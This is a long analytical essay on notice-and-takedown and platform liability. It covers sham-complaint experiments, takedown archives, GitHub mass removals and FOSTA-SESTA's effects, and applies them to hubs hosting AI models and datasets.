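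The American provider asked for a declaration of good faith, as the DMCA requires, and the researchers stopped there. Nas (2004) reports in *The Multatuli Project* that they suspected the provider would have removed the page if they had made the false declaration, because nothing suggested that its staff had looked at the page. The test covered only one company in each country, so it can't separate the effect of the law from how each company handles complaints.

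Nas, who worked for the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom, ran a similar test on ten Dutch providers in 2004. The test used an 1871 text about democracy by Multatuli, the pen name of the famous Dutch writer Eduard Douwes Dekker. Its opening line gave the date, and a line at the bottom stated that the work was in the public domain. A fictitious lawyer with a Hotmail address claimed that the copyright belonged to the E.D. Dekkers society, which was also fictitious.

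Seven of the ten providers removed the text. Yourhosting did so within three hours. iFast also sent the complainant its customer's home address and telephone number, which he had not asked for. Demon and Planet Internet first made him fill in a questionnaire. He added no evidence and gave the telephone number of Rotterdam City Hall, but they still told the customer to take the page down.

Of the three providers that left the text up, only XS4ALL did so because it was lawful. Its lawyer pointed out that Dekker had died in 1887. UPC distrusted the anonymous email address, and Freeler never dealt with the complaint. (Nas had previously worked for XS4ALL and sat on its advisory board, but writes that it received no special treatment.)

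The invented customer never replied to the providers, because Nas wanted to see what they would decide on their own. This probably raised the removal rate. The hosting company Active24 told the complainant that he would have to go to the police or to court if the customer claimed to have permission, so an email from the customer making that claim might well have kept the page online.

### Complaints under India's 2011 rules

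In 2011 India began requiring hosts to act within 36 hours on complaints about many kinds of content, including anything "disparaging" or related to gambling. For *Intermediary Liability in India*, Dara (2011) sent deliberately defective complaints to seven prominent companies. Dara held a Google fellowship at the time, and Google had an interest in such rules.

| Company | Target of the complaint | Response |
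| --- | --- | --- |
| A, search engine | Three websites about gambling | Argued that the rules did not apply to it, but removed every page of all three |
| B, news site | One reader's comment on a proposed new state | Removed all 15 comments under the article |
| C, news site | One reader's comment on legalising gambling | Removed that comment and the seven below it |
| D, web portal | The same three websites | Rejected the complaint, but the links disappeared |
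| E, search engine | The same three websites | Its Indian office denied responsibility, but the links disappeared after seven days |
| F, shopping site | A brand of nappies that supposedly caused rashes | Refused, and threatened legal action |
| G, news site | Two readers' comments on the proposed state | Removed both within 12 days |

Dara counts six of the seven companies as complying too readily. The true number may be five, because company D may have been using company E's search engine. Two of the three websites also offered online gambling, so the search engines may have had good reason to remove parts of them, but the third only published papers on the mathematics of gambling. The readers' comments are clearer examples of over-removal, and companies B and C deleted comments that nobody had complained about.

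The companies did defend material that mattered to their business. The shopping site defended a product that it helped to sell. Company C refused to take down its own article about gambling and explained why, but it deleted what its readers had written about the subject. Similarly, a model hub might contest a notice against a popular base model but remove a hobbyist's adapter without reviewing the complaint.

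### Hosts that ignored well-founded complaints

Every complaint in these tests was unfounded, so the tests could not show how often hosts ignore valid complaints. The Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *Empirical Evidence of Over-Removal by Internet Companies Under Intermediary Liability Laws* (2021) notes that many researchers in this field have a particular interest in protecting free expression, and expresses hope for more data from the other side.

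In an Israeli experiment from 2013, Maayan Perel and Niva Elkin-Koren uploaded clips in pairs, for example one with copyrighted music over harmless footage and another with the footage alone. Half of the video sites removed infringing material after a notice, but only 12.5% of the image sites did, according to Copyright Evidence's research summary, *Perel and Elkin-Koren (2017)*. Most of the image sites' operators were evidently not worried about liability. Some sites also removed lawful material on request.

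A more recent test suggests that the legal basis of a complaint strongly affects how a host responds. Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Reporting Non-Consensual Intimate Media*, posted 50 AI-generated nude images on X and reported half as copyright infringement and half under X's own policy on non-consensual nudity. X removed all 25 images reported for copyright within 25 hours and none of the others within three weeks, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *What does it take to get non-consensual nudity removed online*. Only the copyright notices put X's safe harbour at risk. American law generally recognises no copyright in a picture made entirely by AI, but this does not seem to have delayed the removals.

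Copyright notices sometimes work more slowly. *A Law of One's Own* (Qiwei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a separate study of copyright notices about intimate images, found that web hosts had removed only 4% of the reported addresses within 48 hours. The most frequently reported sites were small.

The Take It Down Act has since given American platforms a legal reason to act on reports of intimate images. The publication Indicator reviewed the reporting forms of 16 apps and platforms in the week before the Act's removal duty began in May 2026 (*Tech platforms are now required by US law to remove deepfake nudes*). A reporting form does not show that anyone acts on the reports, so the X test would be worth repeating.

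### A game with mazes

Fiala and Husovec (2022), in *Using experimental evidence to improve delegated enforcement*, turned notice and takedown into a game for 148 students at Tilburg University. One player acted as the host and another as the uploader, though the instructions called them A and B and never mentioned websites. The host had 15 seconds to decide whether a maze had a solution, which stood in for judging a complaint. The host removed the content by answering "yes" and kept it by answering "no". Half the mazes had a solution and so represented justified complaints. The uploader had 30 seconds to study the maze, because uploaders usually know their own material better than hosts do.

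Both players started each round with 10 tokens, and the payoffs were as follows:

- A removal cost the uploader 4 tokens, whether or not it was correct.
- A wrongful removal cost the host nothing directly. Each time the host wrongly kept content, it faced an additional 10% risk of losing everything it had earned in that set of five rounds. With about 50 tokens at stake, this was an expected loss of about 5.
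- The uploader could pay 2 tokens to send a counter-notice. The computer ignored three out of four. If one got through, the host lost 1 token and could change its decision.

Under these rules, contesting a removal always leaves an uploader worse off on average than accepting it. An uploader who accepts keeps 6 tokens, while one who contests ends up with 8 if the host gives way and 4 otherwise. A counter-notice has a 25% chance of getting through, so even if the host gave way every time one did, the average from contesting would be 0.25 × 8 + 0.75 × 4 = 5 tokens.

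After 15 rounds, about half the groups continued with the same rules, while the others gained access to a dispute body that always ruled correctly. If a counter-notice failed, the uploader could pay 5 tokens to appeal. A host that lost the appeal had to restore the content and pay the uploader 8 tokens, which left the uploader with 11 tokens instead of 6. An uploader who lost the appeal ended the round with −1. If the host never restores content without an appeal, contesting a removal raises an uploader's expected earnings only if the uploader is more than 58% sure of being right.

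| Last 15 rounds | Without the dispute body | With the dispute body |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrongful removals, as a share of hosts' first decisions | 30% | 19% |
| Content wrongly kept, as a share of hosts' first decisions | 12% | 18% |
| Removals that uploaders contested | 12% | 44% |
| Correct final outcomes | 58% | 75% |
| Host's average tokens per round | 9.44 | 8.22 |
| Uploader's average tokens per round | 7.24 | 8.19 |

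Without the dispute body, hosts learned that it was safe to remove content, and uploaders found complaining useless. The hosts' error rate rose from 28% in the first 15 rounds to 42% in the last 15, and most of the errors were wrongful removals.

The dispute body reduced wrongful removals by more than a third, a statistically significant change. It did not significantly improve the overall accuracy of hosts' first decisions, partly because hosts wrongly kept more content. Most of the improvement in final outcomes came from the appeals. Uploaders appealed in 90 of the 97 cases where they could, and won 58 of those appeals. Fiala and Husovec had programmed the dispute body never to make a mistake, so a real one would probably achieve less.

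### Why uploaders rarely contest removals

Real uploaders contest removals even less often than the students did. Fiala and Husovec cite evidence that the share of removals uploaders challenge is often below 1%. In a 2019 survey by Jon Penney, however, 34% of 1,296 people said they would challenge a takedown notice if they received one they thought was mistaken, according to a summary by the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. Women and people with strong privacy concerns were less willing to do so.

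A French government survey from 2020 gives a much higher figure. Among people whose uploads a platform had blocked, 58% said they had challenged the most recent decision, and 56% of those challenges succeeded. The procedure may explain part of the difference, since some platforms let users dispute a block in a few clicks, whereas a DMCA counter-notice carries legal risks.

The maze game tested only one reason uploaders might give up, which is that the host won't listen. It did not cover fear of being sued or a file that isn't worth the trouble. Both reasons seem likely among hobbyists who share adapters for free.

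### What random assignment adds

Fiala and Husovec randomly assigned students to the two versions of the game, so the dispute body is the most likely cause of the difference in results. The researchers also knew the right answer to every maze. Studies of takedown records rarely have either advantage.

*Binge, Bot, Repeat* (2026), a study of video piracy on Telegram, found that Telegram removed a median of 31.4% of reported posts for publishers who wanted the researchers' reports to include context about each infringement, and 12.7% for publishers who wanted only the links. More detailed notices may work better, but publishers who want detail may also have better lawyers or follow up more often, and the researchers do not claim that the added context caused the difference. Randomly choosing which notices included the extra detail would have dealt with this problem.

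The researchers who sent sham complaints knew that most of the material was lawful, but they had no comparison group. They also can't estimate from their results what share of real removals is wrongful, because that depends on how many real complaints are unfounded. A host that deletes everything on request is wrong 5% of the time if 5% of complaints are unfounded, and half the time in the maze game, where half of them are. Estimating the real share requires records of actual notices, such as those that Jennifer Urban and colleagues studied.

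Larger sham tests would help, but they involve lying to companies. Dara acknowledges that some institutions may consider the method unethical, and in the United States a researcher might have to commit perjury.

### A complaint about a model file

None of these experiments involved a model, so their percentages are little guide to what a hub would do. The Dutch providers were selling internet access and web space in 2004, and a large hub today may have trained staff and a proper complaints system. But the providers' failure had little to do with technology. They could have checked the Multatuli text by reading its first line, and most did not. A hub has the same reason not to check the material it hosts, and checking would take it far more work.

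To check the illustrator's complaint, someone at the hub would have to run the adapter, compare the results with her drawings and decide whether any similarity was unlawful. For most files, deletion would be less work. The hub would also find it harder to spot a false complaint. A rival could make a convincing copy of a drawing with another model and attach it to the notice, and the hub could not rule this out without running the adapter itself.

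The maze game only partly supports the idea that hosts over-remove more in difficult cases. With the dispute body in place, hosts got 74% of easy mazes right at the first attempt, up from 61% without it, while the figure for difficult mazes hardly changed, from 56% to 55%. Penalising wrongful removals evidently helps only when the host can tell which removals are wrongful. But hosts wrongly removed about the same share of easy and difficult cases. Fiala and Husovec's figures imply that hosts instead wrongly kept more of the difficult cases, about 25% compared with 7% of easy ones. A hub that had to compensate uploaders might therefore leave more unlawful adapters online.

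Checking was difficult in the game but not expensive, because every host had the same 15 seconds and saved no money by skipping the maze. A hub can save money by not testing an adapter, so hubs could well over-remove more than the hosts in the laboratory did. The fan could make checking cheaper by telling the hub which drawings the adapter was trained on, but admitting that they were the illustrator's might also help her sue.

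The X test suggests that a woman who finds an adapter trained on photographs of her may get a faster response by sending a DMCA notice than by reporting it under the hub's own rules, even after *Cox*. She can send a notice if she owns the copyright, which she probably does if she took the pictures herself. She may need that route because the Take It Down Act probably doesn't cover the adapter itself.

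The EU's Digital Services Act adopts part of Fiala and Husovec's idea. Uploaders can challenge a removal by a larger platform before an independent dispute body, and the platform pays the fees if it loses. But unlike the body in the game, these bodies cannot impose a binding decision, so a hub that loses can still refuse to restore the adapter.

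## What large takedown records show

The sham complaints could not show how many real complaints are unfounded. Records of real notices partly answer this, though they mostly concern search results and computer code.

### A hand-checked sample of 108 million requests

Google forwards most of the copyright notices it receives to Lumen, a public archive. One notice can contain thousands of removal requests, each naming one web address. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice*, Urban, Karaganis and Schofield (2016) drew a random sample from the 108,331,663 requests that entered the archive between May and October 2013. With a team of law students, they checked 1,826 requests by hand, comparing the work the sender claimed to own with the material the sender wanted removed.

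In 4.2% of the requests, the material targeted for removal plainly didn't match the copyrighted work. In a request about the singer Usher's music, the British record industry's trade association targeted a file of the film *The House of Usher*. An agent for the television channel HBO mistook an episode of *New Girl* for the series *Girls*. If the rate holds for the whole archive, about 4.5 million requests had the wrong target.

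A larger share of requests, 28.4%, had some feature that made the researchers doubt their validity, but many of these may have been justified. The most common problem, in 15.4% of all requests, was a formal defect, such as an address that led to a page listing many works, so nobody could tell which one the sender meant. Such a request may still have concerned a pirated film. There was more reason to doubt the 7.3% where the user might have had a fair use defence (the American exception for uses such as parody and criticism) and the 2.3% that complained about something other than copyright. The share of mistaken requests was therefore probably at least 4%, but the sample doesn't show how much higher it was, partly because the researchers gave senders the benefit of the doubt whenever the material had already disappeared.

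Requests to Google's image search were much worse, with about 70% raising serious doubts. One person had sent 53% of all the image search requests, and all of that person's requests were probably invalid. Without them, the doubtful share would be roughly 36%. Most of the other senders were individuals and small businesses, as the illustrator would be. Several hosts told Urban and colleagues that the best predictor of a bad notice was that its sender was new or sent notices only occasionally. Some hosts always have a person read notices from these senders. A hub might therefore examine the illustrator's complaint more closely than one from a film studio's software.

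A post on a University of Akron blog called the research overblown and said it based dubious policy recommendations on incomplete data. The data are certainly incomplete. Web search accounted for 99.8% of the requests, and a search engine removes only the link, not the file. Google withheld duplicate requests and some it had rejected, but this probably made the notices look more accurate than they were. Google also helped fund the work, although the researchers say no funder directed it or saw the results before publication.

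The volume of requests is now far larger. According to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA "Bot War"*, Google Search processed more than five billion requests in 2025, almost two-thirds of them from Link-Busters, a company that works for book publishers. Google took no action on about 3% because it spotted a problem. That figure doesn't measure the error rate, because software probably handles most requests and Google is best at catching mistakes about well-known sites.

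### Hosts that read notices and hosts that automate

Urban and colleagues also confidentially surveyed or interviewed 29 online services. They started with the hundred most visited websites in the United States and asked participants to suggest others, so the group is varied but not statistically representative.

Most of the services were what the researchers call "DMCA Classic". They receive dozens or hundreds of notices a year, and a person reads each one. Public reports from similar sites show that human review can lead to many rejections. In 2014, the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, rejected 76% of the 21 requests it received, and Reddit rejected 62% of 176.

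"DMCA Auto" services receive tens of thousands to millions of notices a year and use software to process them. One carried out requests from a list of trusted senders immediately, with no human review. "DMCA Plus" services go beyond the law's requirements by, for example, filtering uploads, removing every copy of a reported file or letting a film company delete files itself. Only nine of the 29 services had adopted any automated or extra measures, but they included some of the dominant companies in their fields. Automating often led to the extra measures, because rights holders kept pressing for more or threatened to sue.

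Even when a person reads each notice, the service may not really decide whether it is valid. Four services removed everything senders asked them to, and most said they took material down when they were unsure. One described rejecting a notice as "betting the company". A host that wrongly keeps a file risks heavy damages, while the sender of a knowingly false notice owes only the losses that someone can prove. Hamdani and Wu predicted that this imbalance would lead to over-removal.

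Sites with loyal communities and a manageable number of notices were more willing to refuse doubtful takedown requests or ask the sender to withdraw them. They feared losing members to competitors, and many of their lawyers thought resisting was the right thing to do. A model hub that depends on hobbyists has similar reasons to defend them, as long as it receives few enough notices to read.

Automated complaints could change that quickly. The software that large rights holders use looks for matching titles and artists' names, and a model hub has little else to search. A search for the Disney character Elsa would find adapters that draw her, but also one trained on pictures of a dog called Elsa.

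### Why few removals meet an objection

Hosts told Urban and colleagues that users almost never sent counter-notices to contest removals. Only one host or rights holder in the study reported receiving more than a handful a year. The hosts said that notices frightened users, who rarely know much about copyright and must give the complainant their name and address to send a counter-notice. One host described cases in which allegedly abusive ex-husbands had complained about their former wives' pictures to find out where the women lived.

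GitHub, the largest site for sharing computer code, publishes some of the best figures for comparison with a model hub, because its users also upload repositories that other people copy and modify. In 2024 GitHub processed more than 2,000 notices affecting 31,151 repositories, according to TorrentFreak's *DMCA Notices Took Down 31,151 GitHub Projects Last Year*. Uploaders contested, or complainants withdrew, only 41 of the notices (about 2%), so 103 repositories (about 0.3%) stayed online.

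The few users who object seem to do well. TorrentFreak reported that in 2022 GitHub received 36 valid counter-notices and restored the material, and that it heard of no lawsuit over any takedown that year. Complainants evidently preferred to let the material return rather than sue. A hobbyist who gives up for fear of a lawsuit may therefore be overestimating the risk, though someone with a weak case would be unwise to rely on these figures.

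Rights holders have a simpler explanation for why counter-notices are rare: most removals are correct. One told Urban and colleagues that it had sent Google nearly 9,000 notices in two years and received seven counter-notices. Two concerned its own administrative errors, and the other five came from Russian or Ukrainian file-sharing sites whose operators knew it would not sue them there. In the 2013 sample, over two-thirds of the requests targeted the kinds of sites that people mostly use for piracy.

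Both explanations are probably partly right, but the figures can't show how much each contributes, because uploaders who don't object because they infringed look the same in the records as those who are afraid to object. The absence of counter-notices from the 2013 sample is even weaker evidence. American law doesn't require a search engine to tell a website's owner about a complaint, so many of the people affected may never have known.

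### Re-uploads and the fan fiction dataset

Rights holders told Urban and colleagues that users of file-sharing sites replace deleted links almost immediately, sometimes using software. They wanted hosts to remove every copy of a reported file, and some also wanted hosts to keep it from being uploaded again, which is called "staydown". Hosts objected that two people can have different rights to the same file, since one may have a licence or be making fair use of it.

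A dispute at Hugging Face shows why rights holders find takedown frustrating. Archive of Our Own is a non-profit website where fans publish stories about characters from books, films and games. In 2025 a user called nyuuzyou collected about 12.6 million of these stories by going through the site's numbered addresses from 1 to 63.2 million, and uploaded them to Hugging Face as a dataset. According to nyuuzyou's *Dataset Card for Archive of Our Own (AO3)*, each entry includes the full text, the author's name and the tags. In the announcement post, nyuuzyou called it their most expensive dataset so far.

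On April 15, the art website PaperDemon reported that nyuuzyou had copied work from several fan sites. By April 23, all the datasets had been deleted or temporarily disabled after copyright notices, according to *Theft of Fanworks Perpetrated by nyuuzyou*, an entry in the fan-written wiki Fanlore. But nyuuzyou had also uploaded them again by then. Hugging Face's page for the Archive of Our Own dataset still shows the dataset's description, under a message that access is disabled because of a DMCA notice.

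Takedown made the reported copy unavailable within about a week of the news, but it could not recover copies that people had already downloaded or affect any models they went on to train. If someone trained an adapter on the stories, each author would have to file a new complaint against the adapter and show that it reproduced her writing.

It is also hard to remove only the disputed part of a dataset. An author can complain only about her own stories, perhaps a few among 12.6 million, but the hub's easiest response is to disable the whole collection. That probably suited most of the authors in this case, but it would be much less welcome if the hub responded to a complaint about one copied story by removing a million texts that their authors had agreed to share.

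Hugging Face could disable the dataset without deciding whether copying the stories to train AI was fair use, or how much copyright a writer has in a story about someone else's characters. After a valid counter-notice, an author would have to sue before the DMCA's short deadline to keep the dataset offline, and American authors must normally register their copyright first. Few writers are likely to sue over a story they shared for free.

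### Taking down a whole network of copies

GitHub partly addresses the problem of multiple copies. A user who copies a repository creates a "fork", and the original and its forks make up a network. In *A Better DMCA Process* (2014), GitHub promised to stop automatically disabling forks along with the original unless the notice explicitly included them. Under its current policy, GitHub can apply one notice to a whole network if the network has more than 100 repositories and the complainant alleges that all or most of the forks infringe as the original does.

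A few complaints can therefore dominate a year's figures. TorrentFreak's *GitHub Reports DMCA Takedown Record and Surging Anti-Circumvention Claims* counts 2,661 notices and 47,228 repositories in 2025, with nearly half of the repositories in August and November. In the first half of 2024, the number of projects taken down almost tripled from the previous six months, to 18,472, while notices rose only from 964 to 1,041. GitHub's *The nuances and challenges of moderating a code collaboration platform* attributes most of that jump to a single takedown. An increase in removals may thus reflect one popular project and be a poor measure of infringement.

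The best-known mistake involved the AI company Anthropic, which on March 31, 2026, accidentally included internal code in an update to Claude Code, its programming assistant. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026) reports that a file in the update pointed to an archive of nearly 2,000 files, which people copied to GitHub within hours. Anthropic blamed human error in packaging the release. It then sent copyright notices, and GitHub disabled more than 8,100 repositories.

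One of the forks belonged to a developer known as Theo. According to PiunikaWeb (2026), it contained none of the leaked code, only a change he had proposed to one of the tool's instruction files. He had probably copied a repository that Anthropic had made public. The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the notice an illegal abuse of the DMCA. But the sender of a mistaken notice is liable only if it knowingly misrepresented that the material infringed.

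APH Networks' *Anthropic Issues Copyright Takedowns to Scrub Claude Code Leak* reports that Anthropic later withdrew most of the complaint, limiting it to one repository and 96 forks. The narrower complaint covered about 1.2% of the repositories that GitHub had disabled. Anthropic no longer wanted the others removed, though this doesn't prove that they were all lawful. The affected developers had complained loudly on X. Urban and colleagues found that bad publicity is the usual reason a rights holder withdraws a notice on its own initiative. A hobbyist with one obscure adapter would struggle to attract that kind of publicity.

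Other mass removals followed. In November, GitHub applied a complaint from Take-Two, the publisher of *Grand Theft Auto*, to a network of 3,007 repositories connected to an unofficial PC version of Take-Two's latest game, according to GeekRadar's *Why one GTA VI takedown on GitHub covered 3,007 repositories* (2026). Another notice from the company disabled about 6,100 repositories, according to 松本's *『GTA6』無断でのPC移植を巡りテイクツーが新たなDMCA削除要請* (2026).

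The same month, a notice that listed only four files led GitHub to act against 102,000 repositories, more than twice its total for 2025. The files belonged to Wand-Enhancer, which unlocks the paid features of an app for cheating in single-player games. Van der Sar explains in *Takedown Notice Hits 102,000 Wand-Enhancer Repositories on GitHub* that the app maker's agent had looked at several forks and alleged that "all or most" infringed. The allegation may well have been true, because the project told users to build the program in their own forks, which would normally contain the same files.

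The project's developer deleted the four files after GitHub's warning, and the original repository stayed online, but at least some of the older forks did not. GitHub's *DMCA Takedown Policy* gives users about one business day to report that they have made the requested changes, which is very little time for someone who copied a project months earlier and forgot about it.

Model hubs also have large families of related files, such as the 146 derivatives of IBM's Granite 3.1, but GitHub's policy would suit them less well. A new GitHub fork starts as an exact copy, so it is reasonable to suspect it has the same problem as the original. But fine-tuned models, adapters and merges differ from the models they came from. A hub that removed every descendant of a disputed model would delete many files that nobody had examined.

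### Removals under a site's own rules

Hosts also delete material because it breaks their own terms. This matters for predicting the effects of liability, because a host might keep enforcing its own rules even if nobody could sue it.

It is often hard to tell which group a removal belongs to. In the Wand-Enhancer case, GitHub handled at least one repository under both the copyright notice and its own ban on software that bypasses licence checks. According to TorrentFreak, Google blocklisted more than 1.7 billion addresses that rights holders reported in 2025 but that weren't yet in its search results. The DMCA does not require this, because there was nothing to remove. The filters and special deals at "DMCA Plus" services are also formally voluntary, but several companies adopted them to avoid lawsuits.

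The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except those run by the smallest companies, to submit a statement for each removal to the European Commission's public transparency database, saying whether the material was illegal or broke the platform's terms. Most entries cite the terms. But those terms usually forbid illegal material too, and a platform that cites them does not have to identify the law the uploader broke. A hub that deleted a fake nude for fear of a fine could truthfully record the removal as a breach of its rule against sexual content. If platforms do this, the number of removals prompted by the law is higher than the number recorded as illegal but lower than the total.

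A change in the law, such as *Cox v. Sony*, offers another way to separate the two. In its *Developer policy update*, GitHub welcomed the ruling for clarifying that services aren't automatically liable for their users' infringement. Yet eight months later it carried out the largest takedown in its published records. One company's conduct is weak evidence, but it fits the expectation that hosts will keep obeying copyright notices after *Cox*, because the DMCA safe harbour is still worth having and a procedure that already works takes little effort to maintain.

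### Cases that never reach the records

GitHub's public archive leaves out many unsuccessful complaints. According to its transparency site, GitHub publishes only valid notices and removes any URLs where it couldn't find a violation. GitHub said in its *2016 Transparency Report* that it didn't count incomplete notices or disputes that users settled without a notice. Researchers therefore can't calculate how often GitHub refuses requests, and it may appear to comply more often than it does.

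Removals under private arrangements are even less visible. One company that sends notices for rights holders told Urban and colleagues that it could delete files directly from 18 file-hosting services. Some sites allow such deletions without a formal notice, a review or a message to the uploader. Other hosts published nothing about their removals because they feared attracting more complaints or a lawsuit. Public records may therefore overrepresent large companies that can withstand the attention.

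Takedown records don't include infringing files that nobody reports, so a low number of notices can mean that a hub has little unlawful material or that nobody has looked for it. The records also don't show what people decide not to do. A hobbyist might decide not to share a lawful adapter after hearing about mass takedowns, which is a harm of liability, or someone might decide not to make a fake nude for fear of being caught, which is a benefit. Both effects could be larger than anything in the records.

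The gap in public records is even wider for businesses that run or train models. When an inference provider blocks a prompt or a fine-tuning service rejects a set of photographs, there is usually no public file to take down and no notice to archive. Unless the company publishes its own figures, outsiders can't tell how many lawful requests it refuses or how many unlawful ones it accepts.

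## What happened after FOSTA-SESTA

In 2018, FOSTA-SESTA removed part of the Section 230 immunity for sites that carry advertisements for sex, and within days several sites closed sections or shut down. Takedown records, which track the files hosts delete in response to individual complaints, don't show how hosts respond to a change in the law like this one.

Congress did this through the *Allow States and Victims to Fight Online Sex Trafficking Act of 2017*, or FOSTA. Many people call it FOSTA-SESTA because it absorbed parts of a Senate bill, the Stop Enabling Sex Traffickers Act. Sex trafficking means using force, fraud or coercion to make an adult sell sex, or getting anyone under 18 to sell sex by any means.

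FOSTA-SESTA's main target was Backpage, a classified advertising site. Craigslist removed its "adult" section in 2010 under pressure from 17 state attorneys general. Buyers and sellers then moved to Backpage, according to *Sex Trafficking* (2021), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. Trafficking survivors sued sites that published such advertisements and lost because courts held that Section 230 protected the sites, as Judge Millett recounts in *Woodhull Freedom Foundation v. United States of America* (2023).

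### What the law changed

FOSTA made it a federal crime to own, manage or operate an online service "with the intent to promote or facilitate the prostitution of another person". The maximum sentence is 10 years, or 25 if the operator promotes or facilitates the prostitution of five or more people, or recklessly disregards the fact that its conduct contributed to sex trafficking. Anyone injured by this aggravated form of the crime can sue for damages.

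The law also made exceptions to Section 230. A trafficking victim can now bring a federal civil claim against a platform if the conduct behind the claim violates the criminal ban on sex trafficking. States can prosecute platforms for conduct that would violate that ban or, where prostitution is illegal, the new federal crime. The exceptions also cover conduct from before 2018. They mattered mainly to victims and states, because Section 230 had never blocked federal prosecutions.

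Platforms worried most about the word "facilitate", which Congress did not define and which ordinarily means "make easier". A forum where sex workers warn each other about violent clients makes their work easier, and so does a list of companies that will process their payments. Moderation also carried a risk, as it does under any rule that depends on what a host knows. FOSTA kept the older protection for good-faith removals, but the Senate voted down an amendment by Ron Wyden that would have clarified that moderating could not add to a site's liability.

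### Why the law's own effect is hard to isolate

The Senate passed FOSTA-SESTA on March 21, 2018. Craigslist closed its American personals section two days later. On April 6 the Justice Department seized Backpage, and on April 11 President Trump signed the bill.

The seizure of Backpage did not depend on FOSTA. Prosecutors charged its owners and managers under racketeering and money laundering statutes that had existed for decades, and they had closed a smaller site, myredbook.com, in the same way in 2014. Because Backpage was the largest site in the market and disappeared five days before the law took effect, GAO concluded that nobody can attribute later changes in the market to one event or the other.

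When a company closes a section of its site and names FOSTA as the reason, the law is very likely the cause, even if the company had other reasons it didn't disclose. Figures on advertising, arrests and violence are harder to attribute to the law because they reflect the combined effect of the law and the seizure.

### Sections and sites that closed

Craigslist removed all its personal ads, including those in categories that had nothing to do with sex. It blamed FOSTA, saying it "can't take such risk without jeopardizing all our other services". The ads were free to post, so the section brought in almost no money, while a prosecution could have threatened the job and housing listings that funded the company. The hub in the earlier worked example deletes a $2 model for the same reason.

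Craigslist also removed its section for therapeutic services. Eric Koszyk, a licensed massage therapist who had advertised there, lost many of his clients. In 2020 a federal appeals court held that his loss was traceable to FOSTA, so he could challenge the law. His is one of the clearest cases of over-removal on record, because nobody had accused him of anything.

Small operators had fewer resources. Pounced.org, a personals site for fans of cartoon animal characters, shut down because its volunteers could not check every listing. Millett quotes one small site's statement that the law made such sites "much riskier to operate". An organisation for sex workers cancelled a tool for reporting violent clients, and the Woodhull Freedom Foundation, which campaigns for sexual freedom, censored its own publications.

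The evidence about larger companies is weaker. C-Fam, a socially conservative advocacy group, listed changes that companies made in the weeks after the vote. Reddit banned the sale of sex acts, and Google, WordPress.com and PayPal reportedly removed material or accounts connected with commercial sex. Microsoft announced new terms of service for products including Skype and Xbox. Companies revise their terms for many reasons, so the timing alone does not show that FOSTA caused each change.

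### Where the advertisements went

Zeng, Smith and Danaher (2022), in *Internet Governance Through Site Shutdowns*, tracked sex advertisements on 14 sites, including Backpage and Craigslist's personals, from November 2017 to October 2018. The total number of ads dropped immediately when those two closed, but was back near its old level within six months.

To find out whether the closures had caused the growth on other sites, the researchers compared 153 cities. Advertisers in some cities had relied on Backpage and Craigslist much more than those in others. The remaining sites grew most in the cities that had lost the most advertisements, as expected if advertisers were moving. By the seventh month, each advertisement a city had lost led to about 0.73 extra advertisements on the remaining sites. The average over the whole period was about 0.4, because the move took time.

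More than 75% of the increase went to sites outside American jurisdiction. Some sites moved their registrations abroad, including doublelist.com, which went from an American address to Paris in March 2018, and tryst.link, which moved to Britain in August. Users had little trouble finding the replacements. Google searches for phrases such as "Backpage alternative site" jumped in late April, and the new sites looked much like the originals, with listings arranged by city.

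These figures could be wrong in either direction. They leave out social media, which sellers were increasingly using, so displacement may have been greater than 0.73. But GAO reports that spam and scams increased on advertising sites after Backpage closed, perhaps because the new operators could not afford staff to screen listings as Backpage had. Some of the replacement advertisements may therefore have been fake.

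No single site took over. Of the 27 sites that GAO's investigators classified in late 2020, 19 mainly carried advertisements, five were "hobby boards" where buyers review the people they have paid, and three were "sugar dating" sites, which arrange paid relationships. Adult services websites still carry the advertisements, some of which involve trafficking victims, according to *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data at the Individual Level* (2025).

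### Prosecutions and access to evidence

GAO found at least 11 federal criminal cases from 2014 to 2020 against people who controlled sites in the online commercial sex market, including three over Backpage. As of March 2021, prosecutors had used FOSTA's aggravated offence in only one case, charging Wilhan Martono, the owner of CityXGuide, in June 2020. In a 2019 case, they had charged the defendant, Palms, with the basic offence, but the judge acquitted Palms on that count. One person had sued for $26 million in damages under the new crime's civil provision, and the court dismissed the case. No court had ordered an operator to compensate victims under the new crime.

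Justice Department officials told GAO that the law was new, that it could not punish conduct from before April 2018, and that racketeering and money laundering charges already worked well. Gretta Goodwin, who directed GAO's work, told Filter's *Federal Watchdog* that calling the law useless to police "may be premature" after three years. She pointed out that its maximum sentence is longer than the five- to 20-year maximums for the older charges.

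According to a 2019 FBI document cited by GAO, the bureau became significantly less able to identify and locate trafficking victims and perpetrators after Backpage closed. Backpage had generally answered legal requests, and agents knew how it worked. A foreign site may ignore such requests, and going through its government can take months or years. Sellers had also moved to messaging services that encrypt or automatically delete messages.

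Investigators have partly adapted. Researchers now link advertisements for the same person across several sites, and *Linking Multi-Site Sex Ad Data* reports that police and charities have used such data to identify more than 60 potential trafficking victims. Advertisements scattered across many sites can therefore still help investigators, but this figure doesn't show how many victims they would have found if Backpage had stayed open.

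### The best evidence for the law

Supporters' best evidence is Backpage's conduct, which makes it hard to defend the liability shield that stopped victims from suing the company. A Senate investigation in 2017 concluded that the site knowingly hosted advertisements for trafficking victims, including some that described the person for sale as "lolita" or "amber alert", the American name for a missing-child notice. In 2018 the company pleaded guilty to human trafficking in Texas, and its chief executive, Carl Ferrer, pleaded guilty to money laundering and conspiracy, as The Ringer (2018) reported.

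Zeng and colleagues also cite figures from the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Public reports of suspected child sex trafficking rose by 846% between 2010 and 2014, and about three-quarters of them came from advertisements on Backpage. Greater public awareness probably explains part of that rise. According to the GAO, the internet was traffickers' main way of finding buyers in 84% of active federal trafficking cases in 2019 where the method was known.

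All this makes a better case for letting victims sue than for the new crime, because federal prosecutors could already charge Backpage and did. But even before FOSTA took effect, Section 230 didn't block every suit, because it never protected a site from liability for what the site wrote itself. In March 2018, for example, a Massachusetts judge let one woman's claim against Backpage proceed because she alleged that the site had rewritten her advertisement to make her appear to be an adult.

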